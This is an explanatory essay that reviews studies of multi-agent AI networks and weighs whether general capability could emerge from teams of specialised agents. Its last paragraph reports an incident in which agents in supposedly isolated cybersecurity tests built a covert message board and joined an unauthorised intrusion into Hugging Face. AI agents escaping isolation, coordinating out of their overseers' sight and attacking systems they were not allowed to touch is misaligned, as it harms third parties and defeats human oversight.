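Agents also need a way to find and use one another's skills. Tomašev and colleagues think that shared standards, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, may matter as much as the skills themselves. The cost of delegating determines how dense the network becomes. If a specialist would add $10 to the value of a piece of work, but finding, instructing and checking the specialist costs $12, nobody would delegate. If a new standard cut the cost to $8, everyone in the same position would start delegating at once. A modest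 fall in costs could therefore create many new connections, even if no agent had become more skilled.

Tomašev and colleagues allow that the transition to general capability could be gradual or sudden, perhaps after someone introduces a better orchestrator. They warn that people may not notice it immediately. To detect it, they suggest testing whether networks routinely solve tasks that no member can solve alone, across enough kinds of task to count as general. They would also look for stable groups of agents that communicate heavily with one another. Testers could run these checks while a network was developing, so a late discovery might only mean that nobody had run them.

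### A team against a perfect router

A network can look versatile without any integration, as the program with a dispatcher does. To test for integration, we can compare a team's performance with that of a perfect router, an imaginary dispatcher that sends every task to the member that would do it best.

Suppose a coding agent and a writing agent each score 90% on their own kind of task and 0% on tasks that need both skills, such as writing a program and its manual. A router that can only choose between the two agents would also score 0% on these combined tasks. If the coding agent can hand work to the writing agent, and each does its part correctly 90% of the time, the pair succeeds on 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of them.

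| | Coding | Writing | Both | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect router | 90% | 90% | 0% | 60% |
| Team that hands over work | 90% | 90% | 81% | 87% |

The whole 27-point difference comes from the tasks that need both skills. If such tasks made up only a tenth of the work, the difference would shrink to 8.1 points, with the router averaging 81% and the team 89.1%. If consulting each other also lowered the members' scores on ordinary tasks from 90% to 80%, the team would average 80.1%, slightly less than the router.

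A team of language models can exchange many messages and still do worse than a router that sends each question to the team's expert. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of what their expertise allowed, even when the researchers told them which member was the expert. The members tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams did this more. Compromising also made the teams harder to mislead with hostile input.

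### A mathematical case for specialists

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that networks of agents have a mathematical advantage over a single model and are a foreseeable route to AGI. They begin with a problem they call the Average Trap. Suppose a model has one adjustable setting, and its error on a task is the squared distance from the best setting for that task. If the best setting is 0 for chess and 10 for translation, a single model that must do both equally well has to use 5, which gives an error of 25 on each. Two specialists, one set to 0 and the other to 10, would have no error.

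But a real model has billions of settings and can use different ones for different tasks, as the specialised neurons in Han's experiments suggest. The trap exists only if no single combination of settings suits every task, which Liao and colleagues assume.

Their second argument is that specialists need less extra training data to reduce their error than a single model does. In their analysis, a learner that has to cover *d* independent kinds of variation needs about 2*ᵈ* times as many examples to halve its error. That is 16 times as many for 4 kinds of variation and about a million times as many for 20. They assume that each specialist has to cover only the few kinds that matter for its task, while a single model has to cover every kind that any input could have.

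The conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. Liao and colleagues also assume that real tasks occupy small, separate regions of the space of possible inputs. A single model trains on examples from those same regions, so it isn't clear why it would have to learn about the space between them.

The paper claims that there is a best number of specialists, because too few are not specialised enough and too many are hard to route between. But in its formula both sources of error grow with the number of specialists, so error is lowest with just one. For the best number to be above one, the formula would also need to include how dividing the work more finely makes each specialist's task simpler.

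Even if the argument about data is correct, it favours aggregation, because its specialists never use one another's results. It also relies on a nearly perfect router. If no specialist has learned a kind of task, the router has no suitable specialist to send it to, and general capability requires handling such tasks.

Liao and colleagues then consider agents that pass results, including mistakes, along a network. If each agent doubles the error it receives, a mistake by the first of five agents is 16 times as large when it leaves the last one, but if each agent checks its input and halves the error, the mistake shrinks to a sixteenth of its original size. They conclude that the network's error still falls faster than a single model's as training data grows, provided that the total amplification is finite. This condition is weak, and it doesn't determine how much data the network needs before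 it overtakes the single model. Liao and colleagues blame the failures of current multi-agent systems on badly designed connections.

### Competence and coordination in a firm

In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) model how people and AI systems would sort themselves into competing firms, though they stress that the model is not a forecast. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average in each skill, which penalises weaknesses heavily. In their example, a coder has a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the reverse. Either one alone has a competence of 2 ÷ (1/9 + 1/1), or 1.8. Together they average 5 at both skills, so their competence is 5.

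Imas and colleagues call this gain mosaic intelligence, and it requires members with different weaknesses. A team of two coders would still have a competence of 1.8, and copies of one AI model all have the same weaknesses. A team of people can therefore outperform an AI that is more competent than the team's average member.

A separate quantity, coordination, determines how large a firm should grow. In the example, output per member is highest at this size:

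best size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − coordination) − 1

The best firm size is 6 members when coordination is 0.75, 34 at 0.95 and 174 at 0.99. When coordination is above 1, output per member keeps rising however large the firm becomes, and in a large enough market nearly all production moves to one AI firm. This change can be sudden even if the members' other skills stay the same.

Testing members individually would miss some of this. The example includes a coordinator whose skill is 1 at both coding and writing but whose coordination is 0.97. She is the weakest worker on her own, but adding her to a balanced team of six raises its total output from about 83 to 91.

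The model derives what would follow if skills combined in this way, without showing that they do. It averages the coder's and writer's skills to give them the benefit of both, which assumes a basic level of successful cooperation. Imas and colleagues consider current AI agents fairly poor at coordinating. They cite a study in which multi-agent systems failed on 41–87% of tasks, and an estimate by Noam Brown of OpenAI that coordination between agents accounts for less than 10% of recent breakthroughs.

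### Teams and single agents on the same budget

A team of five agents may do better than one agent simply because it uses five times as much computation. In a fair comparison, both use the same amount.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 configurations. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and the system pooled their results. Centralised teams had an orchestrator, decentralised teams had direct communication between agents, and hybrid teams had both. The prompts and tools were the same throughout.

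| Task | Team | Change from a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | Centralised | +80.8% |
| Web browsing | Decentralised | +9.2% |
| Planning in a game | All four kinds | −39% to −70% |

These are relative changes, so if a single agent scored 30%, a gain of 80.8% would raise the score to about 54%, and a loss of 70% would lower it to 9%.

A financial question often divides into parts that several agents can research at once, but in the planning game each step limits the next, and a team has to spend part of its budget on messages. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent scored above about 45%, since there was less left to gain. By the researchers' measure, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times in centralised teams, where the orchestrator could catch them.

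The financial result is the closest experimental support for the example in *Distributional AGI Safety*. But the single agent had the same tools, so the gain seems to come from dividing and checking the work, not from combining skills that no single agent had in full.

It may also depend on the kind of financial work. *The More the Better?* (2026) compared single agents with teams at reviewing financial memos. It measured separately how well a reviewer distinguishes real problems from false alarms, a score called d′, and how readily the reviewer flags problems. In one version of the test, the teams' d′ differed from the single agents' by only +0.01, −0.09 and −0.03 for three models. Other versions gave small differences in both directions. The teams flagged problems more readily with all three models, but a user could probably get the same effect by telling a single agent to be stricter.

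*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares single agents with five kinds of team on questions that require several facts in sequence, such as where the director of a particular film was born. Single agents and teams had the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model produces while reasoning. The table shows average accuracy across four models and two sets of questions.

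| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Team working in sequence | Debating team | Team with a judge choosing an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

Some teams did better than the single agent at 100 tokens, but neither could do much useful reasoning with so few. The single agent was ahead at 1,000 tokens, and several kinds of team nearly matched it at 10,000. Debating teams sometimes came first with the strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, though usually by margins that could be due to chance.

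Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with a theorem from information theory. Messages between agents can't contain more information about the answer than the full material the agents wrote them from. A single agent with all that material could in principle write the same messages to itself and reach the same answer, so an ideal single agent never does worse than the network.

Real models don't always use long or confusing material well, so Tran and Kiela tested a single agent and a team working in sequence on deliberately corrupted text. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still did better. When they replaced 70%, the team did better, perhaps because handling the question in stages helped it filter out the random tokens.

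The theorem also assumes that one agent can have all the information. In a patchwork network, a bank's agent might have records that it can't share with an agent at another company, so neither could complete a joint task alone. This is a better argument for the patchwork hypothesis than the financial report, but these experiments don't test it, because each team consisted of copies of one model answering a question that a single copy could read in full.

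*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen* (2026) reports that optimising a single agent raised its score by 0.097, while optimising a three-role team raised the team's score by 0.112. The difference could easily be due to chance. Even with two to three times as much computing, the team only tied with the single agent, at 0.739 each.

Teams did better on creative tasks. In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026), ideas from teams of GPT-4.1 agents scored 0.298 on average, compared with 0.253 for a single agent. The comparison used the best-performing team design for each model, which favours the teams, and three or six agents would normally use more computing than one. Still, creative work benefits from variety and doesn't require a group to agree on one correct answer. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) similarly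 concludes that teams tend to gain on tasks that divide into parallel parts and can lose on tasks whose parts depend closely on each other.

### Which part of the network is general

Most of these agents run on language models, which are already broadly competent. If a network succeeds only because of that breadth, it shows that organisation can extend general competence, but not that general competence can come from narrow parts.

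Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, accepts this dependence. He sees a language model as a necessary store of patterns that lacks a layer to select the relevant ones, check the reasoning, remember commitments and decide when to stop. In one experiment, he showed models two examples that used a minus sign to mean addition, and every leading model he tested then gave 11 as the answer to 8 − 3. He takes this as evidence that a little context can switch a model abruptly from one pattern to another. But 11 is a sensible answer after those examples, so the result doesn't show that the models lack control. In Chang's account, the general system would be the model together with its coordination layer, much like a model with a harness.

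*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) describes large groups of agents as a possible route from AGI to superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than large human organisations. That route starts with AGI, so it does not require general intelligence to emerge from specialised agents.

The analogies behind the patchwork hypothesis have the same weakness. Tomašev and colleagues compare networks of agents to companies and markets, which achieve things that no individual could. But companies and markets consist of people, who are already general. An accountant faced with something unexpected can read the new rules, phone a colleague and work out what to do, but a program that only extracts figures from documents can't.

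Researchers could test the hypothesis by replacing the broad models in a successful network with narrow programs, one at a time. If the network in the financial example still worked after B, C and D were replaced with simple tools but failed after A was, most of the generality would lie in A, which has to understand the request and decide how to divide it up. If A could do the whole job with the same tools and the full computing budget, A would be the general system and the others would be its tools. The strong form of the hypothesis requires a network that handles unfamiliar kinds of task even though every member, including any orchestrator, is narrow, and none of these experiments has produced one.

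A successful network of that kind would be general as a whole, though it might be hard to say where it ended. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents could form a group agent, as people do in a corporation, with aims and beliefs that differ from its members'. This fits a network that keeps its goals and records while individual agents come and go, but it fits less well if agents assemble for one report and then disperse. If the network also included people, Tomašev and colleagues would still call it a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, provided it hired them only for narrow jobs and set its own objectives. If people set the objectives and divided up the work, much of the generality would come from them.

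Agents can also form a network that nobody intended. Imas and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026, when about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests found a shared store of software packages and used it to build a message board. The agents exchanged about 70,000 messages, and roughly 700 agents took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face. Imas and colleagues treat this as a failure of coordination, because the agents acted on false shared beliefs about how the test was scored instead of doing their assigned tasks. The incident shows that agents can organise themselves without a designed orchestrator, and that testing them one at a time may not reveal what they can do together. It is poor evidence that generality can emerge from narrow parts, since each agent ran on a broad model.
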